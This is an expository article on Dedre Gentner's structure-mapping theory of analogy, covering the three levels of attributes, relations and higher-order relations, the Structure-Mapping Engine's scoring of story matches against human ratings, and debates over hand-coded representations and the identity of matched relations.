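# Gentner's three levels of structural match and their use in testing analogy in language models

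## The three levels in Gentner's theory of analogy

Structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in full in 1983, is an account of how people understand analogies. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, call it perhaps the best-known theory of analogical reasoning in cognitive science. The theory sorts what two situations can have in common into three levels. The situations may contain similar objects; the objects may stand in the same relations to one another; and those relations may be connected in the same way, for instance because one event causes another in both situations. Psychologists have used the levels to write pairs of stories that match at one level and differ at another. More recently, researchers have given such stories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to test whether the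 models respond to a story's structure or to its surface features.

### Why counting shared features fails

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that two things A and B are more similar the more features they share (A ∩ B) and the fewer features each has that the other lacks (A − B and B − A). Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, accepted this as a fair account of literal similarity, such as the likeness between two star systems, but argued that it fails for analogy.

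An electric battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something. Whether they have similar shapes doesn't make the analogy stronger or weaker. Arithmetic shows more clearly that shared features don't improve an analogy. In Gentner's example, 3:6::2:4 and 3:6::200:400 are equally good analogies, although most people would consider 3 more similar to 2 than to 200. Only the relation "twice as great as" matters, and it holds in both.

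A more sophisticated model of the time treated concepts as points in a space. To complete "horse is to zebra as dog is to ...", the solver draws an arrow from horse to zebra, draws a parallel arrow starting at dog, and picks the concept where it ends, perhaps fox. Gentner and Clement (1988), in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*, granted that such a space can capture that a hawk is larger than a dove. But it has no good way to express that a hawk pursues a dove, and is even less able to express that one event causes another. Gentner proposed sorting features by their form, which determines which of them an analogy carries over.

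### Attributes, relations and relations between relations

Gentner describes a person's knowledge of a situation as a set of objects together with statements about them. An object need not be a solid, separate thing. A rabbit, a rabbit's ear and a herd of rabbits all qualify, as long as the person treats each as a whole. A statement consists of a predicate, which is whatever the person asserts, and its arguments, which are the things the person asserts it of. The number and type of the arguments fix the level:

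- An **object attribute** has one argument. LARGE(x) is an attribute, and so is YELLOW(sun).
- A **first-order relation** has two or more arguments, all of them objects. Examples are COLLIDE(x, y) and STRIKE(y, z).
- A **higher-order relation** has at least one relation among its arguments. In CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)], the collision of x with y makes y strike z, so CAUSE links two events where COLLIDE links two objects.

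Higher-order relations can themselves serve as arguments, so the levels continue upwards. A relation is second-order if it links first-order relations, third-order if it takes a second-order one as an argument, and so on. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1986), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, an account of a computer program that applies the theory, turned this into a formula. Objects have order 0, and for any predicate P

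$$\text{order}\,[P(a_1, \ldots, a_n)] = 1 + \max\,[\text{order}(a_1), \ldots, \text{order}(a_n)].$$

COLLIDE(x, y) therefore has order 1, and the CAUSE statement above has order 2. LARGE(x) also has order 1, so Gentner uses the number of arguments to distinguish attributes from first-order relations. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) warned in *The Structure-Mapping Engine* that this sense of "order" is unrelated to the one in "first-order logic". In logic, order depends on what the variables range over, whereas here it measures how deeply one statement nests inside another.

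Grammar is a rough guide to telling attributes from relations in ordinary prose. In *Metaphor as Structure Mapping*, Gentner (1990) asked trained judges to score people's interpretations of metaphors for attributes and for relations. The judges tended to give high attribute scores to adjectives and concrete nouns, and high relation scores to transitive verbs ("X chases Y"), comparatives ("X is longer than Y") and prepositions ("X is inside Y").

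The guide is rough because the same fact can often take either form. LARGE(x) looks like an attribute, but a large star and a large mouse differ enormously in size, so "large" must mean something like "larger than a typical member of its class", which compares two things. Gentner's answer is to count only relations between objects *within* the situation. LARGER THAN(sun, planet) is a relation because the sun and planet both belong to the solar system, while a comparison of the sun with a typical star, which lies outside it, remains an attribute. More generally, a logician can always rewrite a three-place relation R(a, b, c) as a one-place predicate Q(x) that is true in exactly the same cases. Gentner concedes this and replies that the representation has to follow the way people think about the situation. That is a reasonable reply from a psychologist, but it makes the level of a fact depend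 on how somebody construes it. A researcher who wants to sort the contents of a text into levels must therefore first decide how a reader would encode them.

Gentner's definition awkwardly classes events with a single participant as attributes. In *Structure-Mapping*, a four-page conference version of the theory, Gentner (1982) illustrated causation with CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), FALL(y)]. FALL(y) is an attribute by the definition because it has one argument, even though falling is an event. The 1983 article replaces FALL(y) with STRIKE(y, z).

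### The mapping rules

An analogy of the form "a T is like a B" uses a familiar situation, the base B, to explain another, the target T. The hearer pairs each object in the base with an object in the target, which Gentner writes as $M: b_i \rightarrow t_i$. The hearer then takes statements that are true of the base and replaces the base's objects with the target's. Three rules determine which statements carry over to the target.

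1. *Discard attributes of objects:* $A(b_i) \nrightarrow A(t_i)$. That the base object is red or round gives no reason to expect the same of its partner.
2. *Try to preserve relations between objects:* $R(b_i, b_j) \rightarrow R(t_i, t_j)$. If one base object collides with another, the hearer supposes that their partners collide too.
3. *To decide which relations to preserve, choose systems of relations:* $R'[R_1(b_i, b_j), R_2(b_k, b_l)] \rightarrow R'[R_1(t_i, t_j), R_2(t_k, t_l)]$. Here $R'$ is a higher-order relation such as CAUSE. Relations that such a link ties together have priority over relations that stand alone.

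Rule 3, which Gentner calls the systematicity principle, was the main addition in the longer 1983 article. In the conference version, she had said only that higher-order relations "can also be mapped". In the longer article, she uses them to select among the first-order relations.

The relation R is the same on both sides of each arrow. Gentner insisted on this because if the relations only had to be similar, one would have to explain what makes them similar, which she thought would lead to an infinite regress. The relations must be the same concept, but they can be worded differently. In Gentner and Markman's example, "Jupiter travels slower than Mercury" matches "Jupiter's rate of motion is lower than Mercury's".

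Later statements of the theory also include two explicit constraints on pairing objects. Each object can have at most one partner, and when two relations match, their arguments must match in the corresponding places. In the proportion 1:3::3:9, for example, matching identical objects would pair the two 3s, but this would put the larger term of one ratio opposite the smaller term of the other. Gentner and Markman instead pair 1 with 3 and 3 with 9, which preserves the ratio.

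People do not necessarily apply the rules in numbered order. Gentner described the hearer as first deciding which objects correspond, but she added in a note that this was a simplification. A hearer who does not know which objects correspond can work it out from matching relations, and a complex analogy has far more relations than objects.

### The solar system and the atom

Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system. The sun pairs with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. A hearer who knows the following facts about the solar system should treat them like this:

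| Fact about the solar system | Level | Result for the atom |
|---|---|---|
| YELLOW(sun) | Attribute | Dropped |
| MASSIVE(sun) | Attribute | Dropped |
| DISTANCE(sun, planet) | First-order relation | DISTANCE(nucleus, electron) |
| ATTRACTIVE FORCE(sun, planet) | First-order relation | ATTRACTIVE FORCE(nucleus, electron) |
| REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) | First-order relation | REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus) |
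| MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) | First-order relation | MORE MASSIVE THAN(nucleus, electron) |
| HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) | First-order relation | Dropped |
| CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)] | Higher-order relation | CAUSE[ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus)] |

Rule 1 removes the sun's yellowness and great mass. The comparatives MORE MASSIVE THAN and HOTTER THAN have the same form, take the same two objects and are at the same level, yet only the first carries over, and nothing in either relation alone explains the difference.

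The explanation lies in what each is connected to. Weaken the attraction between sun and planet, and the distance between them grows, all else being equal. Make the planet the more massive of the two, and the sun would revolve around the planet, so REVOLVES AROUND must reverse as well. Gentner expresses these dependencies as a set of equations that must hold together:

$$F_{\text{grav}} = \frac{G\, m_p m_s}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$$

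Here $m_p$ and $m_s$ are the masses of planet and sun, $a_p$ and $a_s$ their accelerations towards each other, $R$ the distance between them and $G$ the gravitational constant. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more, and that is why the planet does the circling. For the atom the equations have the same shape, with the charges $q$ of electron and nucleus in place of the masses in the fraction, and with a constant that Gentner sets at −1:

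$$F_{\text{elec}} = \frac{-q_e q_n}{R^2} = m_e a_e = m_n a_n$$

The match is not perfect. In the solar system, mass determines both the strength of the pull and which body moves more. In the atom, charge determines the strength of the pull, but mass still determines which body moves more, so MORE MASSIVE THAN carries over.

Temperature does not appear in the equations. If the sun cooled to the planet's temperature but kept the same mass, the planet would keep orbiting. HOTTER THAN is therefore isolated from this system of relations, and rule 3 leaves it out of the analogy. In Gentner's view, the hearer does not need to know the physics to see this, because a vague sense that force, mass and motion belong together is often enough.

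Her second example shows why she wanted a rule about form and not one about content. Someone explains how a warm house loses heat in cold weather by saying that heat is like water, and the hearer knows two things about water:

1. A lid sits on top of a vessel of water: AND[CONTAIN(vessel, water), ON-TOP-OF(lid, vessel)]
2. A hole in a vessel of water lets the water escape: CAUSE{AND[PUNCTURE(vessel), CONTAIN(vessel, water)], FLOW-FROM(water, vessel)}

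Water corresponds to heat, the vessel to the house and the lid to the roof. The useful idea is that water runs out of a punctured vessel, and the lid is irrelevant. Systematicity favours this idea because its structure has more layers. If AND counts as a relation, as it does for Falkenhainer and colleagues, the statement about the puncture has order 3 and the statement about the lid has order 2. A rule that analogies favour causes would give the same result, but it would leave analogies about space or quantity outside the theory. Gentner rejected the rule that people pick whatever is appropriate, because it is too vague and because analogies can convey inappropriate ideas. The hearer decides afterwards whether the resulting inference is true or even sensible, much as a reader can parse "Man bites dog" before deciding whether to believe it.

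The argument requires causal information to have a more deeply nested representation than static description, which Gentner says will usually be the case. If somebody encoded the lid in three layers and the leak in two, the rule would select the lid. The example also fits rule 1 poorly. PUNCTURE(vessel) is formally an attribute because it has one argument, but the causal chain begins with it. The 1989 wording by Falkenhainer and colleagues avoids this problem because it says that people discard descriptions of objects only when these play no part in a larger relational structure.

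### Kinds of comparison

Gentner used the same distinctions to separate analogy from other comparisons, according to how many attributes and how many relations the hearer can carry from base to target. Her table of these comparisons has four rows and leaves out mere appearance, which she describes in the accompanying text.

| Comparison | Attributes carried over | Relations carried over | Example |
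|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | The K5 solar system is like our solar system. |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like our solar system. |
| Abstraction | Few | Many | The atom is a central force system. |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun. |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system. |

Analogy and abstraction have the same entries, but they differ in how much the hearer has to ignore. "Solar system" brings to mind a yellow sun, which the hearer has to ignore. "Central force system" names only a structure in which one unspecified object attracts another, so there is nothing to ignore. Petersen and colleagues note that more recent work treats abstraction as one of the processes within analogical reasoning instead of a separate type of comparison.

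Gentner calls the contrast between literal similarity and analogy "a continuum, not a dichotomy": if two situations share relations, they become more literally similar as they share more attributes. A second continuum runs from analogy to general law, as the objects in the base lose their particular features and become more like variables. Gentner suspected that learners move along both. She and Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist, watched one man trying to understand how water behaves in a narrowing pipe. He began with water in a constricted hose, moved on to trains changing speed and balls hitting walls, and finally stated Bernoulli's principle, that velocity rises and pressure falls in the constriction. This is a single informal observation, and Gentner labelled the idea a conjecture, but she gave a plausible reason for it: close matches come to mind easily but share so many features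 that the learner cannot tell which ones matter.

The table has only one column for relations, so it does not separate first-order relations from higher-order ones. As a result, it has no row for two stories in which the same things happen to similar characters, but for different reasons. Gentner and two colleagues wrote stories of this kind for experiments published in 1993, and the label "mere appearance" came to cover them too. In 1983 the label meant shared attributes with hardly any shared relations, but in the story research it often means shared objects and events without shared causal structure, which is better called a surface match.

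### What researchers now accept and what they dispute

The early evidence mostly concerns the distinction between attributes and relations. Gentner asked people to interpret comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" and had judges classify the responses. Relations dominated the interpretations, but not the same people's descriptions of the separate objects. One participant's description of a cigarette included chopped tobacco in a paper roll, but the same person's interpretation of the comparison mentioned only damage that appears after a period with no sign of it. In the 1990 experiment, ten college students rated the aptness of metaphors on a five-point scale. Metaphors based on relations ("A tire is a shoe") averaged 2.86, and those based only on attributes ("Pancakes are nickels") averaged 2.30. The sample is small, and the results don't distinguish higher-order relations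 from other relations. Clement and Gentner tested higher-order relations directly in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* by asking people to predict new information about a target. People predicted information that followed from a causal system matching the base, rather than equally plausible information that matched the base only in isolation.

Four decades on, Gentner's encyclopedia article *Analogy* (2025) reports general agreement on the core of the theory, which is that people align like relations and pair objects according to their roles in the common structure. It also reports considerable convergence on a list of seven phenomena, including systematicity, one-to-one pairing, the possibility of matching relations between quite unlike objects, and the tendency to fill in the target with whatever would complete the shared structure. Gentner is a leading party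 in the field she is summarising, but Petersen and colleagues also describe mapping as the crux of analogical reasoning.

Object similarity also affects mapping, which qualifies rule 1. Mapping is easier when corresponding objects look alike, and harder when objects that do *not* correspond look alike. Attributes therefore affect how people reach an interpretation, even though people may leave them out of the finished one. According to Gentner and Kurtz (2006), a rich object match can also outweigh the relational structure when that structure is shallow, as in "The road is a silvery ribbon", but people then see a surface resemblance, not an analogy.

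Researchers disagree more about what else guides the mapping. Keith Holyoak defined analogy in 1985 as similarity with respect to a goal, and he and Paul Thagard later proposed that a reasoner balances three pressures: one-to-one structure, similarity of meaning, and relevance to the purpose. A mapping can therefore break the one-to-one pattern if the other pressures are strong enough. Gentner and Markman object that people understand "Philosophy is language idling" without any prior goal. This shows that a goal is not necessary, but it does not rule out that goals affect the mapping when people have them. In Gentner's own account, goals play a role at a later stage, when the reasoner evaluates the result.

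Researchers also disagree about whether the same process handles analogies in every subject. Some, including Holyoak, argue that causal analogies need their own kind of processing, because causes let people predict whether an outcome will occur. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) defend a single process, pointing out that one-to-one mapping and systematicity both appear in a wide range of tasks, from visual perception to conceptual change. If causal analogies do need their own processing, tests that use CAUSE as the standard higher-order relation measure something narrower than analogy in general.

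Researchers have also long argued about how people retrieve analogies from memory. Early studies found that people are mostly reminded of past cases that resemble the present one on the surface, even though relational matches would help them more. Critics replied that memorising an experimenter's stories is unnatural, and that people produce plenty of analogies when they want to persuade somebody. A later study used films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to build a persuasive analogy. Seventy percent drew on the film when the new scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it did not. Gentner takes this to support the original finding, but adds that experts get better at retrieving purely relational matches in their own field.

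The newest controversy Gentner lists is whether large language models can reason by analogy. She contrasts a 2023 study, in which GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems, with a 2024 study by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, who found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did substantially worse than people on problems that were not in the training data. Both models are several generations old by the end of 2026.

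## Encoding two stories and scoring their match by computer

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a computer program that applies Gentner's mapping rules to descriptions of two situations and scores how well they match. Falkenhainer and colleagues published the full algorithm in 1989, after running it on more than 40 examples. To write the program, they had to settle questions that a verbal theory can leave open, such as how much a shared cause should add to the score. SME can't process English text, so somebody has to translate each story into predicates first, and that translation can largely determine the score.

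### From two descriptions to a mapping

Falkenhainer and colleagues explain the steps with two physical situations. Water runs through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher, and heat passes along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. SME receives these statements, in no particular order:

| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| CAUSE[GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)] | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
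| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| LIQUID(water) | LIQUID(coffee) |
| FLAT-TOP(water) | FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

PRESSURE, DIAMETER and TEMPERATURE are functions, which pick out a quantity belonging to an object, rather than attributes or relations. The heat description has no CAUSE relation. It includes the facts that the coffee is hotter and that heat flows, but not that the first causes the second.

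SME first looks for statements that could match, without checking whether the matches are compatible. Attributes and relations match only if the predicates are identical, so GREATER can match GREATER but not FLOW. Functions can match even if they differ, so TEMPERATURE can pair with PRESSURE or with DIAMETER, because each appears inside a GREATER statement. The program pairs objects only when they fill the same position in two matching statements. The FLOW statements pair beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat and pipe with bar, while the LIQUID statements pair water with coffee. SME finds 14 local matches in all.

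Some of these local matches conflict, since water cannot correspond to both heat and coffee. SME therefore combines the matches into the largest sets that satisfy the theory's two constraints. Each item can have only one partner (one-to-one mapping), and if two statements match, their arguments must match too (parallel connectivity). SME also groups matches whose base statements belong to the same larger statement, so the pressure difference and the flow of water end up in the same set because CAUSE links them.

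Three interpretations remain. One pairs the pressure difference with the temperature difference, and water flow with heat flow. Another pairs the diameter difference with the temperature difference. The third pairs only water with coffee, because both are liquids with flat tops.

Next come the candidate inferences, statements that the base suggests about the target. In the flow interpretation, both arguments of CAUSE have partners on the heat side but CAUSE itself has none. SME copies it over, replacing each object and function with its partner:

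CAUSE[GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)]

SME has inferred that the temperature difference causes the heat flow. If the heat description had not mentioned a flow, SME would have inferred one, with placeholders for whatever corresponds to the water and the pipe. It does not infer that the coffee is wider than the ice cube, because nothing connects the beaker's diameter to the matched statements. SME does not check whether its candidate inferences are true, and leaves that to other programs or people.

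Researchers still use these constraints to define what a program must do to implement Gentner's theory. In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) compare SME with language models on four criteria: one-to-one mapping, parallel connectivity, systematicity and the projection of inferences.

### How depth raises the score

The last step is to score each interpretation. A simpler calculation than the program's shows why connected relations score higher than separate ones. Each matched predicate gets 1 point and adds half its score to each predicate among its arguments. Objects are not scored. Three unconnected relations score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the three matches are instead a CAUSE and the two relations it links, CAUSE scores 1 and adds 0.5 to each of the others, so the total is 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.

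Causes in a story often form a chain. If A causes B and B causes C, then B is an argument of two CAUSE statements and receives half a point from each. The two CAUSE statements score 1 each, A and C score 1.5 each, and B scores 2. The total is 7, whereas five unconnected relations would score 5. Passing points down from relations to their arguments therefore favours connected systems without a separate rule for systematicity.

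The real program works on the same principle with different numbers. Each local match collects evidence from several sources:

| Source of evidence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both statements use the same attribute or relation | 0.5 |
| Both statements use the same function | 0.2 |
| Their arguments could match | 0.4 |
| The statements have the same order (functions excepted) | 0.3 |
| Their orders differ by one (functions excepted) | 0.2 |
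| A match one level up passes evidence down | 0.8 of that match's own evidence |

SME combines two pieces of evidence $a$ and $b$ for the same match into $1 - (1 - a)(1 - b)$, so no single match can score above 1. It scores an interpretation by adding the scores of all its matches, including those between objects.

The interpretation that pairs water with coffee contains three matches: LIQUID with LIQUID, FLAT-TOP with FLAT-TOP, and water with coffee. The LIQUID match has evidence of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which combine to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79. The FLAT-TOP match also scores 0.79. Each passes 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632 to the match between water and coffee, which therefore scores 1 − (0.368 × 0.368), or about 0.865. The three scores add up to 2.44, the figure that Falkenhainer and colleagues report for this interpretation.

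Because of the ceiling, depth raises the score less than in the toy version. With the program's weights, and still leaving out objects, three unconnected relations score 2.37, while a CAUSE and its two relations score about 2.64. The gain is 11 percent, compared with 33 percent in the toy version.

The scores can still separate a good interpretation from a poor one. When SME compares the solar system with the atom, its best interpretation matches the sun's greater mass with the nucleus's greater mass and scores 6.03. Another interpretation has the same object pairs but matches the sun's higher temperature with the nucleus's greater mass, and scores only 4.04. TEMPERATURE and MASS are different functions, so the match between them scores lower. More importantly, temperature is isolated from the other relations, as it is in Gentner's own account, so this interpretation leaves out attraction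 and orbits.

Gentner's theory does not determine the weights. Falkenhainer and colleagues say they had not systematically tested how much the results depend on them, although in early trials the ranking of interpretations did not seem very sensitive to the weights. The weights affect only the ranking, because SME builds the interpretations before it scores them.

### Analogy mode and literal-similarity mode

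SME can run with different sets of matching rules. In literal-similarity mode, it matches any identical predicates, including attributes. In analogy mode, it ignores an attribute unless it is part of a larger relation that also matches. The weights are the same in both modes, so the modes differ only in which local matches they start with. The shared attributes LIQUID and FLAT-TOP produce a match between water and coffee in literal-similarity mode but never in analogy mode.

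In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) link each mode to a different human judgment. They hold that analogy mode should predict judgments of soundness, because soundness depends only on shared relational structure. Literal-similarity mode should predict judgments of similarity, because similarity depends on the overall match, including the objects.

Another mode, mere appearance, matches only attributes and first-order relations. Falkenhainer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a story about Karla, a hawk. A hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at Karla and misses. She offers him some of her feathers, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the analogy match, Gagrach attacks a small country called Zerdia with missiles that miss. Zerdia offers to sell Gagrach its computers, and Gagrach promises not to attack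 again. In the surface match, Zerdia is an eagle who gives a sportsman feathers so that he will promise to leave eagles alone, and he later kills her with a bolt that carries those feathers.

In analogy mode, the story about the country scores 22.4 against Karla's story, and the story about the eagle scores 16.8. In mere-appearance mode the order reverses, with 7.7 for the eagle story and 6.4 for the country story. The eagle story does fairly well even in analogy mode, partly because, as encoded, it shares some causal links with Karla's. In both, for example, the bird's offer leads to the man getting feathers.

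The Karla scores also show that the depth weighting may contribute little in practice. The analogy match has 19 matched statements and the surface match has 14, a ratio of 1.36, while the ratio of their scores is 1.33. For this set, counting the matched statements would have separated the two stories about as well.

### Program scores and human ratings

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus encoded nine of their 20 sets of such stories by hand. For each encoded set, they ran SME in analogy mode twice, pairing the source story first with its analogy match and then with its surface match. They then compared the scores with the soundness ratings that readers had given the same pairs on a scale from 1 to 5.

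| Story set | SME, analogy match | SME, surface match | Readers, analogy match | Readers, surface match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karla, hawk | 23.5 | 17.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Julius, mule | 26.0 | 21.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Percy, squirrel | 19.5 | 17.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Steak, dog | 38.5 | 33.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Boris, business | 39.0 | 34.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Morris, prisoner | 45.5 | 28.5 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Fred, shepherd | 55.0 | 45.5 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
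| Pioneers, divide | 21.5 | 19.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Cobra, Pierre | 51.0 | 47.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

SME scored the analogy match higher than the surface match in all nine sets, and readers rated it as more sound in all nine. To test whether larger score gaps went with larger rating gaps, Gentner and colleagues subtracted the surface match's score from the analogy match's score in each set, did the same with the ratings, and found a correlation of .73 between the differences. The story about Morris the prisoner had the widest gap on both measures. For the story about Cobra and Pierre, readers rated the two matches as almost equally sound, and SME gave them similar scores.

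The correlation of .73 supports the program, but with only nine sets, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .13 to .94. SME's scores also grow with the number of statements in the stories. The surface match for Cobra and Pierre scores 47.5, twice the score of the analogy match for Karla, though readers rated the two about equally sound. Falkenhainer and colleagues warned in 1989 that the score was not adjusted for size and so could not be used to compare entirely different analogies. Subtracting one score from the other within a set partly corrects for this, but longer stories can still produce larger differences.

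The result also does not show that people weight shared structure the way SME does. A simpler measure, such as a count of shared relations, might have ranked the pairs in the same order. Gentner and colleagues say the fit shows that the program's constraints are consistent with what people do, but does not prove that they are psychologically real.

### What the encoder decides

SME matches the form of statements, so two encodings that mean the same thing can produce different results. Analogy mode ignores LARGE(x) when it stands alone, but if an encoder writes the same fact as a comparison with a standard, GREATER(SIZE(x), STANDARD), SME can match it with any other GREATER statement. Falkenhainer and colleagues discuss a similar pair, RED(block) and COLOR(block) = RED, which are logically equivalent but which SME treats differently. They assume that a person has the fact in mind in one form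 or the other at any given time. If so, one encoding is correct for that person at that moment, but an encoder can't tell which one from the text of a story.

The match also depends on how much detail the encoder records. Two stories recorded only as GREEK-MYTH and NORSE-MYTH have no predicate in common, but they become identical if both are recorded as MYTH. If the encoder describes everything the characters do each microsecond, trivial matches swamp the useful ones. Falkenhainer and colleagues suggested running SME repeatedly, adding or removing detail, until a match of useful size appears.

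The published encoding of the Karla stories shows how much judgment it takes to encode a story. In the story about the country, the attack fails because the missiles are "badly aimed". The encoding states that Zerdia's computers were *not used for the missiles* and has a CAUSE linking this to the failure of the attack, but it has no predicate for bad aim. The encoding of Karla's story likewise states that the feathers were not used for the hunter's weapon, with a CAUSE linking this to his miss. A reader could easily infer this from the "crude arrows that had no feathers", but the statement about the computers is harder to infer because the story never connects them with the missiles. SME nevertheless counts this causal link among the matches between the two stories.

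The encoding also labels the hunter WARLIKE, although the stories use that word only for Gagrach. WARLIKE is an attribute, so this has no effect in analogy mode, but it adds to the country's score in mere-appearance mode. Both choices make the stories more alike than their wording does, and the research team knew which stories were supposed to match.

The team took precautions against fitting the encoding to the desired answer. They kept the matching rules fixed across their simulations of human judgments and built up a standard vocabulary for describing stories. They also tested SME on descriptions generated by other programs. For water and heat flow, an automatically generated description led to fewer spurious interpretations than many handwritten ones. But people still had to encode the stories. Gentner and colleagues stopped at nine sets because encoding the rest, together with the unrelated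 stories in the experiment, would have taken too long. More recently, researchers have begun using language models to encode stories.

### The dispute over hand-coding

In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) attacked the practice of giving a program ready-made descriptions. They argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle. If so, researchers can't defend a program like SME by supposing that some other module will one day supply its input. They complained that such programs work on very small descriptions with the relevant information "selected and ready for immediate use", and they predicted that rigid hand-coding would turn out to be a dead end. On this view, most of the insight in comparing the atom to the solar system lies in picking out mass, attraction and revolution from everything one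 knows about the two, so a program that is given these in matching predicates has little left to discover.

Their alternative was Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves puzzles about strings of letters. Given that abc changes to abd, Copycat has to work out what aabbcc changes to, and one answer is aabbdd. It builds its description of the strings while it compares them. It may describe ttt as a group of three letters or as a group of t's, and it can discard a description that doesn't help solve the puzzle. It can also match some different concepts, such as "successor" and "predecessor".

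Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that Copycat also depends on hand-coding. Its designers decided in advance which concepts could match one another and gave each link a number. Burns (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a review of Hofstadter's book of the same name, raised a related point about the small procedures Copycat runs, which its designers also wrote in advance. These criticisms weaken Copycat as an alternative, but SME's encodings still depend on the people who write them.

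The better reply was Phineas, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses SME to learn about physics. In one example, Phineas receives a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water but has no theory of heat. It searches its stored examples for similar behaviour and finds a case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME pairs pressure with temperature, and Phineas then uses SME again to transfer the explanation, creating a new process that works like liquid flow. Phineas fills in missing details, such as what serves as the pipe, from its general knowledge of the physical world, including that an object immersed in a liquid is in contact with it. Finally, it simulates the new process to check whether it would produce the observed temperatures.

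Phineas shows that SME can help build a description as well as compare finished ones. Forbus and colleagues counted 88 relations in one Phineas example, compared with 15 in a typical Copycat problem. They also pointed out that SME's inputs usually include irrelevant and misleading statements, such as the beaker's diameter in the water example, so the program has to select among possible matches.

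Still, people wrote the physical theories that Phineas uses, and a physics simulator describes every situation in the same tidy vocabulary, which writers of stories don't do. Much of the objection therefore remains valid for the Karla stories. The comparison with readers tested a human encoder and SME together, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from each.

Forbus and colleagues accepted that comparing two things can change how people describe them. In an experiment by Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Gentner, participants listed what pairs of drawn creatures had in common. One creature had an ambiguous fourth bump on its hand. People who compared it with a three-pronged creature said that both had three prongs, while people who compared it with a four-pronged creature said that both had four. Forbus and colleagues denied that this makes perception and comparison inseparable.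 They argued that breathing and blood circulation also depend on each other, yet physiologists learn a great deal by studying each separately. This answers the claim that perception and comparison can't be separated in principle, but if comparing two stories changes how readers understand them, an encoding written before the comparison may not capture the readers' final understanding.

### How alike two relations must be

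SME requires matched relations to be identical. Some limit on meaning is evidently necessary, but it need not be this strict, since people can see that a woman who bestows a fortune and one who bequeaths it are doing similar things. Falkenhainer and colleagues tested the program without the rule, letting any predicate match any other. The simple comparison of water and heat then produced 74 local matches instead of 14. Four interpretations tied for the highest score, and two of those paired the beaker's diameter with the coffee's temperature. The program also made the nonsensical inference that the coffee's being liquid was greater than the ice cube's diameter.

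Identity applies to concepts, not words, so Gentner and colleagues assume that "bestow" and "bequeath" break down into simpler elements, including one that roughly means "give", and that SME matches this shared element. The Karla encoding does something similar by using OBTAIN both for the hunter getting feathers and for Gagrach buying computers.

If nobody has made this adjustment in advance, a program must make it during the comparison. Phineas used a method called minimal ascension, which allows two different relations to match if they share a close ancestor in a hierarchy of concepts and the match would help align a larger structure. The further apart the relations are in the hierarchy, the less the match counts.

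Forbus and colleagues prefer *re-representation*, which means rewriting the statements until they contain an identical part. LOUDER(Fred, Gina) and BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee) have no predicate in common. They match when rewritten as GREATER(LOUDNESS(Fred), LOUDNESS(Gina)) and GREATER(SIZE(Bruno), SIZE(Peewee)), with loudness corresponding to size. This keeps the rule of identity but applies it after the rewriting. As evidence that people do something similar, Forbus and colleagues cite work by Laura Kotovsky and Gentner with four-year-olds. The children were initially at chance at matching a pattern such as black-grey-black with big-little-big, but they improved after intensive practice within one dimension, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry.

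A program could avoid rewriting by looking up the similarity of each pair of relations in a stored table. Gentner and Kurtz (2006), in *Relations, Objects, and the Composition of Analogies*, object that such a table would be implausibly large and that similarity depends on context. "Down" corresponds to sadness in "been down so long" but to immorality when a political party sinks to new depths of corruption, so a single stored value for "down" and "sad" cannot cover both uses.

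Gentner and Kurtz also tested how much difference between relations people will accept. The Karla stories suited this test poorly because their matching relations outnumber their matching objects and form deep causal structures. Gentner and Kurtz instead used pairs of single sentences that varied in how well the relations or the objects matched. The relations in "John bought the pamphlet" and "Alex took the pamphlet" overlap without being synonyms, since both men obtain a pamphlet. "Alex folded the pamphlet" has the same object, but folding has no such overlap with buying.

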